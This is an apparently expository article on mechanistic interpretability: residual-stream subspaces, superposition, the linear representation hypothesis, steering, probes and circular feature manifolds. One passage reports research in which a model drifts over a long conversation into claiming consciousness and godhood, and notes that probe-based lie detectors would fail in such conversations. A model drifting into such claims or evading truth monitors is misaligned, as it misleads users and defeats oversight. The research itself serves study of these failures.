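# Feature directions, manifolds and superposition in transformers: finding the subspace a mechanism reads or writes

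## What a transformer layer reads and writes

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. It then updates these vectors layer by layer until the last layer predicts the next token. Mechanistic interpretability studies how these updates produce the prediction.

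The vector at each position encodes many properties at once, such as which word is there, whether it is plural, what language the text is in, and perhaps a guess about the next word. A *feature* is a property of this kind that the model represents and may use. A *mechanism* is one identifiable step of the computation, such as a single attention head, and it usually depends on a small part of the vector and changes a small part. Each part may be a single direction, a flat subspace of several dimensions or a curved surface, and several features may share it. There are several competing methods for finding these parts for a given mechanism, all of which rely on a few facts about how transformers add vectors.

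### The residual stream

The *hidden state* is the vector at one token position after one layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of it that most of the field now uses. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither replaces the hidden state. Each computes a vector and adds it on, so that after L layers

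h = e + attn₁ + mlp₁ + attn₂ + mlp₂ + … + attn_L + mlp_L,

where e is the embedding, the token's initial vector. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative. To "read" from the stream means to multiply the hidden state by a weight matrix, and to "write" means to multiply a result by another weight matrix and add the product back. The words carry no more than that.

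Before each read, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size (normalisation). Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed part of this step into the neighbouring weights, which leaves one scale factor per hidden state. That factor depends on the whole vector, so a mechanism's response to its own directions shrinks somewhat when the rest of the vector grows. Some newer designs, known as hyper-connections, carry several parallel streams and mix them with learned matrices. But *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) finds that most of the interpretable structure in the model it examines is in one stream from layer 4 onward.

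### A little linear algebra

The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results: a·b = a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d. If a has length one, a·b is how far b extends along a. Two vectors are *orthogonal*, or at right angles, when a·b = 0.

*Projection* onto a subspace keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of h is Ph, where P = UUᵀ. Multiplying h by Uᵀ gives its dot product with each column, and multiplying the result by U sums the columns weighted by those dot products.

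The *rank* of a matrix W is the number of independent directions in its output. It is also the smallest r for which W = p₁q₁ᵀ + … + p_r q_rᵀ. Multiplying an input by W takes the dot product of the input with each q, then adds up the p's, each weighted by the matching dot product. The q's span the *read subspace* of W, and the p's span its *write subspace*. An input orthogonal to every q gives an output of zero.

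### Attention heads

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. A layer runs many heads in parallel, and each adds its result to the stream. In each head, the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V map a hidden state down to a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers each. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps back up to the full size of the hidden state.

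Let x_i be the hidden state at the current position and x_j the one at the same or an earlier position. The head first computes a score for each j, the dot product of the query at i with the key at j. Apart from a constant divisor, this score equals

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to one. The head adds the sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j to position i, where W_OV = W_O W_V. The query-key matrix W_QK determines which positions the head reads from, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what information it takes from them and the directions in which it writes that information. A head might use one set of directions to find the subject of a sentence and another to copy the subject's grammatical number.

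Both products pass through the short vectors, so neither can have a rank above 64 or 128. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states and 128-dimensional heads, at least 3,968 dimensions of the source state have no effect on what a head copies. A head has three read subspaces (for queries, keys and values) and one write subspace, all determined by the weights alone. The singular vectors of the two products give directions within these subspaces, and the singular values rank them by strength. The weights also show whether one mechanism can pass information directly to a later one. Nothing passes directly if the product of the earlier mechanism's writing matrix and the later one's reading matrix is zero.

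### MLP neurons

An MLP consists of neurons that act on one position at a time. A neuron of the older type takes the dot product of the hidden state with its input vector w_in, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and adds its output vector w_out to the stream, scaled by the result. Llama, Gemma and many other current models use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors:

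activation = Swish(w_gate·h) × (w_in·h),

where Swish is a smoothed ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so one gated neuron may add w_out on one input and subtract it on another.

A neuron can read and write nearly the same direction, opposite directions or unrelated ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured the cosine between w_in and w_out (their dot product after scaling both to length one) in twelve models. The median cosine was positive in the early and middle layers, where many neurons strengthen the direction they detect, and negative towards the end, where more of them remove it. For a group of neurons, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the input vectors as the direction the group reads and a weighted sum of the output vectors as the direction it writes. This is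 a convenient summary, but a group of fifty neurons can respond to up to fifty separate directions, and the sum gives only one.

### Why single neurons are often the wrong units

Many single neurons and single coordinates of the hidden state are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find features by examining them one at a time. A rotation alone can cause this. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, each coordinate holds one feature, but rotating the plane by 45 degrees makes each coordinate respond to both. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this rotation loses no information, because the two directions are still orthogonal and rotating the plane back restores the original values.

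Such a rotation of the residual stream also makes no difference to the model. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. An MLP computes W_out σ(W_in h), where σ is the nonlinear function. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ = I, and replace h by Qh, W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. Qᵀ cancels Q inside the brackets, so σ receives the same input as before. The MLP's output is the old output rotated by Q, and the next layer's rotated weights cancel that rotation in the same way. The proof assumes the common form of normalisation, which only divides by the vector's size. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, but the network can be rewritten in an equivalent form that avoids this problem.

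*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that applying a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter transformer changed the loss by less than changing the random seed does. However, in a typical layer of the same model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extremely large values, which should not happen if the stream has no preferred axes. Elhage et al. provisionally attribute these values to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Models they trained with random rotations built in learned just as well, so the special coordinates look like a by-product of training rather than something the computation needs.

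Although neurons are a poor unit of analysis in the residual stream, they are a reasonable one inside the MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A rotation there would change the result, so the neuron axes have a special status. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, with every other neuron held at its average value. Sets of coordinates from the MLP's output, after the multiplication by W_out, had to be roughly a hundred times larger to do the same.

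### Two answers to "where is the feature?"

A feature represented as a direction has a *writing direction*, the vector added to the hidden state when the feature is present, and a *reading direction*, the vector whose dot product with the hidden state is the feature's value. The two coincide only if the feature's writing direction is orthogonal to those of the other features.

Suppose two features have the writing directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and take an input on which feature 1 has the value 2 and feature 2 the value 3. The hidden state is

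h = 2w₁ + 3w₂ = (3.8, 2.4).

Reading feature 1 along its own writing direction gives w₁·h = 3.8, which is too high by 1.8. The excess is *interference* from feature 2. Reading along v₁ = (1, −0.75) removes it, because v₁·w₁ = 1 and v₁·w₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The result is 3.8 − 1.8 = 2, which is correct and stays correct whatever value feature 2 takes. The cosine between v₁ and w₁ is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The second entry of v₁ is there only to subtract the interference from feature 2. For feature 2, the reading direction is v₂ = (0, 1.25).

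The difference has consequences for anyone who wants to edit the hidden state:

| Edit | New hidden state | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3.8, 2.4) | 2 | 3 |
| add w₁ | (4.8, 2.4) | 3 | 3 |
| add v₁ | (4.8, 1.65) | 3.56 | 2.06 |
| remove the projection onto w₁ | (0, 2.4) | −1.8 | 3 |
| remove the projection onto v₁ | (2.52, 3.36) | 0 | 4.2 |
| subtract (v₁·h)w₁ | (1.8, 2.4) | 0 | 3 |

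Adding the reading direction disturbs feature 2, and neither projection deletes feature 1 cleanly. A clean deletion uses v₁ to measure how much of feature 1 is present and w₁ to subtract that amount.

For any number of features, Shi and colleagues split the result of a linear reading into three terms:

v₁·h = (v₁·w₁)f₁ + [(v₁·w₂)f₂ + (v₁·w₃)f₃ + …] + v₁·ξ,

where the f's are the feature values and ξ is whatever part of the hidden state the features leave unexplained. A good reading direction makes the bracket small. With two features in two dimensions it can be zero for both. Once features outnumber dimensions, as superposition allows, no set of linear readings can make it zero for all of them.

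A formula from brain imaging research by Haufe and colleagues (2014) converts the reading direction into the writing direction by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If the two features in the example vary independently with variance one, the matrix times v₁ is exactly (1, 0), which is w₁. If they tend to occur together, the result also contains some of w₂.

The gap also appears in trained models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) builds a continuous family of directions. One end is the difference between the average hidden states with and without a concept, and the other is that difference corrected for how the states vary within each group. In the two-dimensional example, with feature 1 switched on or off independently of feature 2, the first end is w₁ and the second is v₁. In three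 models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best changed the model's behaviour was always closer to the uncorrected difference than the direction that best detected the concept was.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, where a direction that separates real from invented names lies about 83 degrees from the direction that makes the model decline to answer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "the name is unfamiliar" and "refuse" are arguably two features rather than two views of one. The paper's more useful finding is that two nearly orthogonal directions each separated real from invented names almost perfectly. High accuracy therefore does not single out a direction, let alone identify the one that some mechanism in the model uses.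 A neuron may well read along w₁ despite the interference.

### The task and the main tools

The task is to name the directions a mechanism reads, the directions it writes, and the evidence for each. The weights limit which directions it can read or write, but a head that could read 128 dimensions may use only three of them on a given text. The weights also do not directly show which features lie in those dimensions. To find those features, researchers rely mainly on four tools.

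A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a labelled property from hidden states. Its weight vector is a candidate reading direction.

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the hidden state on one input with the same part from another input, then runs the rest of the model. With the projector P from above, the new state is h − Ph + Ph′, where h and h′ are the hidden states on the first and second inputs. If the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, the subspace carries what the hypothesis assigns to it. Galeone and colleagues copied whole hidden states in layers 20 to 25 from a run that produced plain JSON into a run that wrapped the JSON in formatting marks, and the marks disappeared in all ten trials.

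*Steering* means changing the hidden state along a chosen direction or path, most simply by adding a multiple of a vector, and observing the output. It tests that direction or path as a candidate for writing.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its units are called *latents*, and they may or may not match features of the model. Each latent has an encoder vector, which helps determine when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the sum. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) finds that because these two vectors can differ, an SAE can keep overlapping decoder vectors that a stricter design would push apart. The usual way to test a latent is to set it to zero, which subtracts its decoder vector from the stream. *What Does a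 Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that this tests claims about what the latent writes, but claims about which inputs activate it need evidence from the inputs.

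## When a feature is one direction

The worked example in the previous section gave each feature a single writing direction, the same on every input. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that trained networks represent features in this way. Its current wording comes from Elhage and colleagues (2022). Most probing, steering and dictionary methods rely on it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025. Many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

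### What the hypothesis claims

"Linear" can mean three things here, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate:

- Changing the feature, with everything else held fixed, shifts the hidden state along the same vector in every context.
- A linear probe recovers the feature's value.
- Adding a vector to the hidden state changes the feature in the model's output and leaves unrelated features alone.

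A direction that detects a feature may not reproduce the effect of switching that feature on. Suppose that switching a feature on moves the hidden state from (0, 0) to (1, 5) in one context and from (0, 1) to (1, −4) in another. A probe that reads the first coordinate always detects the feature. But the two shifts are (1, 5) and (1, −5), and their average, (1, 0), matches neither. Adding that average produces states the model never reaches on its own. A probe can also succeed on information that later layers don't use, so Lee and colleagues separate claims about whether a representation forms from claims about whether the model uses it.

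The hypothesis also varies in scope. In its *strong* form, every feature a network uses is a direction, so a single counterexample refutes the hypothesis. The *weak* form, that some features are directions, can't be refuted, because its defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim name one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. The feature counts as linearly represented in that setting if some linear map predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance.

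Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write down a more useful middle position:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + p₁ + p₂ + …

Each c is a fixed direction, each a is a positive strength, and each p is a point on some curved set. Only a few terms are present for any one input. The strong form has no p terms. We can then ask how much of a hidden state each kind of term accounts for.

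### Word pairs and the last layer

The most exact version of the hypothesis concerns the model's final step, where the model has a context vector λ and a stored vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y is the next word is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)).

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ in nothing else, such as king and queen or man and woman. The concept is linear in the word vectors if every difference, γ(queen) − γ(king) and so on, is a positive multiple of one vector g. It follows at once that g is a reading direction. When we compare only two words, the denominators of the softmax cancel, which leaves

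log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ·g,

where α is a positive number that may differ from pair to pair.

Writing the concept means adding a second vector, l, to the context, which should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". So l·g must be positive, and l must be orthogonal to the reading direction of every concept that can vary freely alongside gender. Language is one such concept, because king, queen, roi and reine all exist. The previous section's example had the same orthogonality condition, v₁·w₂ = 0.

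### Why cosine similarity can mislead

The training objective does not fix the angle between two concepts, because it depends only on the products λ·γ(y). If we replace each γ by Aγ and each λ by (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ, for any invertible matrix A, these products and the model's predictions stay the same, but the angles between word vectors can change. For example, if A sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), two concepts that were orthogonal now have a cosine of 0.71, and someone who measured it might conclude that the concepts were related.

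Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with a *causal inner product*, defined as one that makes freely varying concepts orthogonal. To find one, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a randomly drawn word is French says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. One solution is then

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Changing coordinates by A turns the covariance into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the A's cancel. In the example, if the covariance was originally the identity, its new inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and the product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is zero again. The same matrix turns the reading direction into the writing direction, l = Cov(γ)⁻¹g. The formula is one choice among many, since the assumptions leave one free scale per dimension.

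In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, including verb tense, plurals, capital cities and translation between languages. For 26 of them, the difference between the two words in a pair aligned with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female vector to the context "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

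They also found that most unrelated concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. This is poor evidence that the inner product captures meaning, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64. Lee and colleagues add that rescaling by the covariance can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. The word-pair and steering results do not depend on this near-orthogonality.

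The method also requires two-valued concepts and pairs of single-token words, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. Park later extended the method to concepts without an opposite, such as "is an animal", in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, and estimated representations of more than 900 such concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The theory applies only to the last layer, but probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

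Cosines between directions are more trustworthy in the residual stream than inside an attention head. In the residual stream, the change of coordinates that leaves the model intact is a rotation, and rotations preserve angles. Inside a head, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that one can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix, and W_K by its inverse transpose, without changing any attention score. The cosine between two query vectors therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce. Rotary position encodings, which most current models use, restrict the choice of matrix but do not remove the problem. Linear structure is preserved even when angles are not, because parallel differences between vectors stay parallel under any invertible matrix. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that,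 under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

### Why training might produce directions

The simplest explanation is that every layer reads the residual stream through a matrix, so any later layer can read a feature stored along a direction with one dot product. Training should therefore favour storing features this way. This is plausible but remains a conjecture.

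Researchers have proved, with some restrictions, that a feature is one direction at the softmax output. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) model text as a list of two-valued concepts. Each word stands for one combination of values, and a context settles some of the concepts and leaves the rest open. If the model gives the same odds of female over male for every word pair in all contexts that leave gender open, then λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) equals λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man)) for the context vector λ of each such context. The two differences then agree within the space that these context vectors span. The odds match in this way when the concepts are statistically independent, but concepts in real text seldom are.

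Jiang and colleagues' other proof does not need it. In a context that settles the gender, such as "She is the", the correct probability of "king" is zero. A softmax probability approaches zero only as the dot product grows without limit, so training keeps increasing it. They prove that gradient descent then turns the difference vectors of all pairs towards one common direction, the one that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. The proof treats one concept in isolation, with a simplified loss, fixed context vectors and unlimited training. A version that also trains the context vectors requires the vectors to start out orthogonal and equal in length. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for one concept had average cosines of 0.97 or higher. In LLaMA-2, they found a weaker form of the same pattern.

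Normalisation can also create a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show this for truth in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two subjects with their attributes, such as "capital of France, Paris". In each sequence the attributes were either both correct or both random. The trained layer adds the attribute it predicts for a subject and subtracts the one in the sequence. If the two match, they cancel and the hidden state is shorter. Normalisation divides the state by its length, so its other components end up larger after a true statement than after a false one, and a linear probe can detect the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the attribute's position, true and false statements are linearly separable with normalisation but not without it. The proof assumes uniform attention, orthogonal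 word vectors and weights with the structure observed in training.

Tracking truth in this way helps a model only if false statements tend to occur together. In a corpus of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. The effect is real but small. In this experiment, "true" means only "the attribute that usually follows this subject".

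How often a subject and object appear together in the training text also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Merullo and colleagues in which a linear map from subject to object worked for relations with frequent pairings, such as country and capital, but failed for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Whether frequency causes the linearity is still open.

### From word analogies to steering

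The idea that a feature is one direction began with word vectors, where king − man + woman landed near queen. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a broader one. Later work used linear probes to recover the truth of statements, the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. In a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, the first linear probes looked for "black" and "white" pieces and were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Later probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly, but by whose pieces they were rather than by color.

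Most of that evidence concerns reading. Steering tests whether the same vector works in every context, and often the vector does not. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred next week. For each behaviour, he took 250 questions, recorded the hidden state in layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat after each answer, and averaged the differences between the two states. Adding this average to the hidden state on new questions worked well for some behaviours and badly for others.

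Two measurements on the training data predicted where steering would be reliable, and both can be computed before any steering. The first is the cosine between each question's difference in hidden states and the average difference. The second is how well the two groups of hidden states separate along that average difference. Steering was reliable where the cosines were high and the groups separated.

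Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour, but his data also allow more mundane explanations. Activation differences will also point in different directions if the wording of the questions adds noise, or if one label covers several behaviours, each with its own direction. Using the same datasets, Tan and colleagues had earlier traced part of the problem to the model's preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Braun also built vectors from seven styles of prompt, which pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. That result is hard to reconcile with each behaviour having one true direction.

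### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

A direction can also track a feature on one kind of text and its opposite on another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with either answer filled in. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the answer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their margin is the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the incorrect one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores the incorrect answers as more factual overall.

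Telling the model it was "opposite day" and giving it a couple of examples was enough to turn the margin negative. The probe had apparently learned something closer to "the answer expected here" than to "the true answer". Lampinen and colleagues then retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that its direction had to work in those contexts too, and replayed longer conversations to the model. In one, the model eventually claims to be conscious, and in another it talks at length about the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for basic science questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

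The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Replaying a script written by another model worked as well as a live conversation. When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the margin rose and fell depending on which model was speaking. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed weaker changes than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed hardly any.

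The direction most likely tracks what the current speaker would assert, which matches the truth in short, ordinary prompts. If the whole axis had reversed, the science questions would have flipped too. If so, the feature may still be linear, but "truth" is the wrong name for it. Either way, a lie detector built on the probe would fail in the very conversations where someone needed it. In separate steering experiments, Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. However, they tried only a handful of conversations and did not show that the model uses the directions their probes found.

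### A feature stored as a size

In both of those cases, there could still be a linear feature under a better description. To find a clear failure of the strong form, one has to look at gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single hidden vector forward. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained these networks to memorise and repeat up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 possible tokens. Giving each token at each position a separate direction would take nearly 300 directions, but the smallest networks had 48 or 64 dimensions.

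Those networks used one direction per token and stored the token's position as the magnitude along that direction. Suppose the first token gets weight 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. For the sequence "b a a", the reading along a's direction is 0.11. The digits encode the position of each "a", but no linear reading can extract it. For example, a test of whether the second token is "a" should give yes for readings of 0.1, 0.11 and 1.1, and no for 0.01 and 1, but no threshold separates the two groups. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest weight, receives it back as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves the next token with the largest weight. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion* representation.

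They tested it by trying to replace one token in the stored sequence with another. The first two methods below swap linear subspaces, one for each position or one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third adds the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The figures are the share of successful edits:

| Hidden size | One subspace per position | One subspace per neighbouring pair | Onion edit |
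|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

This refutes the strong form as a general law about neural networks, but not the weak form. Larger networks with the same architecture used linear subspaces instead. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar to the onion representation, but did not test it. Onion representations also suit only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. In the largest networks, both the linear and the onion edits succeed (bottom rows of the table), so success with one kind of edit does not rule out another description.

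### Signs that one direction is not enough

The most direct check uses matched pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature. The differences between their hidden states form the rows of a matrix. If the feature is one direction, the matrix has one large singular value and the rest are small. Several large ones suggest that the feature needs more dimensions, but most signs like this could also appear when the feature is one direction, so that possibility should be ruled out first.

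| Sign | Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched pairs disagree | The pairs differ in wording, or the label covers several features | Repeat with one template and a narrower label |
| A linear probe fails where a nonlinear one succeeds | The feature is linear under another definition, as in Othello | Probe for related properties |
| The probe's score reverses in a new context | The probe reads a correlated feature | Use inputs on which the two features disagree |
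| Steering helps on some inputs and backfires on others | The strength is wrong, or the model favours one answer token | Vary the strength and swap the answer labels |
| Swapping one dimension between inputs does nothing, but swapping several works | The single dimension was badly chosen | Refit it from several starting points |

We can tell before running any experiment that some features, such as the day of the week, are not one direction. The steps from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on back to Monday add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive multiples of one nonzero vector.

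Mackey and colleagues propose a label-free test of whether a feature is one direction. If a feature is a direction c with strength a, changing the strength moves the hidden state along c, parallel to the feature's contribution ac. If the feature instead runs around a circle centred on zero, changing it moves the state at right angles to its contribution. They therefore estimate the tangent space, the directions in which the hidden state can move locally, and project the state onto it. This keeps the linear features and removes the circular ones.

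A 16-dimensional network learned both to add numbers modulo 53, using circles, and to copy a list of values. Keeping only the projection preserved the copying and reduced the addition to chance, and keeping only the remainder did the reverse. In three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, Mackey and colleagues found most of the interpretable content in the projected, linear part. But they measured that content with a linear readout, which is likely to miss information stored in a curve.

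## When a feature is a curve or a surface

The days of the week cannot lie along one direction, but they do fit on a circle. Number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, and give each one the point

d(k) = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

The circle has an *intrinsic dimension* of one, because a single number, the angle, locates any point on it. Its *ambient dimension* is two, because the smallest flat subspace containing it is a plane. A *feature manifold* is a curve or surface on which the values of one feature lie.

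"Two days later" is a rotation of this plane by 4π/7, or about 103 degrees. It moves Monday, at (1, 0), to Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97). The same matrix works for the other six days, including the step from Saturday to Monday. No reading direction can put all seven days in order, because a dot product with a fixed vector rises around one half of the circle and falls around the other. The first coordinate, for example, is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A reading direction can order at most five consecutive days correctly.

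### Bending the circle into more dimensions

On a plain circle neighbouring days are close together, so a little noise can make Monday look like Tuesday. Extra coordinates that go round faster, called *harmonics*, push them apart:

d(k) = (a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …), with θ = 2πk/7.

The angle θ still determines the whole vector, so the intrinsic dimension of the curve stays at one. The ambient dimension grows by two with each harmonic. The table gives the distances between days when every vector has length one:

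| Share of squared length in harmonics 1, 2, 3 | Ambient dimension | One day apart | Two days apart | Three days apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 80%, 20%, 0 | 4 | 1.04 | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| a third each | 6 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Adding a weak second harmonic separates neighbouring days better and keeps their order. Three equal harmonics separate neighbours best, but they put all seven days equally far apart, so the distances no longer show the order.

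Harmonics also let later layers read out more functions of the angle. A linear reading of a plain circle is always a single sine wave in the angle, but with more harmonics it can have a sharp peak at one day. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest this as a reason for a model to bend a curve through more dimensions than it seems to need. They plotted the day and month circles of Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that curves which look round from above also rise and fall in the third dimension. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model counts characters, explains such ripples as the best low-dimensional approximation to a pattern of similarities that would need many dimensions to represent exactly.

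### When two dimensions are one feature

A cloud of points in a plane could also be two separate features that happen to share it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that separates the two cases. They call a multidimensional feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

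- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The inputs fall into two groups that do not overlap, and in one group b is constant. Their example is the breed of a dog, where each breed has its own axis.

A two-dimensional feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift splits it into two independent parts, a and b, and no straight line contains a sizable fraction of its points. A unit circle is irreducible. Its parts are not independent, because b must be 0 when a is 1 but can be 1 or −1 when a is 0, and a straight line contains at most two of its points.

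Real data never fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between the two parts (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), minimised over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a single line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

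To find candidates, they grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their decoder vectors and rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which points vary most, in decreasing order. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. All three showed circular arrangements, usually in the second and third components. The first component varied with how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

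Seven isolated points are weak evidence for a circle, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data. Points between the days would be stronger evidence. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". The first was nearer to Monday on the circle and the second was nearer to Wednesday.

### Swapping the day

None of this shows that the model uses the circle. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

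In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the hidden state at the day's token to that day's point on a circle. They then replaced the probe's reading with another day's point, which they calculated from the formula for the circle without a second run of the model. They set the part of the hidden state outside the probe's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this moved the answer almost as far towards the new day as replacing the entire hidden state did. It usually worked better than swapping the first five principal components.

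The plane found by the autoencoder gave similar results, though in layer 8 of Mistral its effect was slightly weaker than the trained probe's. When the same planes were applied two layers earlier, the probe's had almost no effect but the autoencoder's still worked, which suggests that the probe had partly fitted details of its own layer.

The two coordinates of the circle are therefore enough for the model to identify the day in the question. The model could then rotate them to get the answer, or a later layer could recognise the day from its position and look up the answer. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits a rotation, but it also fits a layer that takes the dot product with each of the seven day vectors and picks the largest, since scaling a point does not change which product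 is largest.

### Several manifolds in one hidden state

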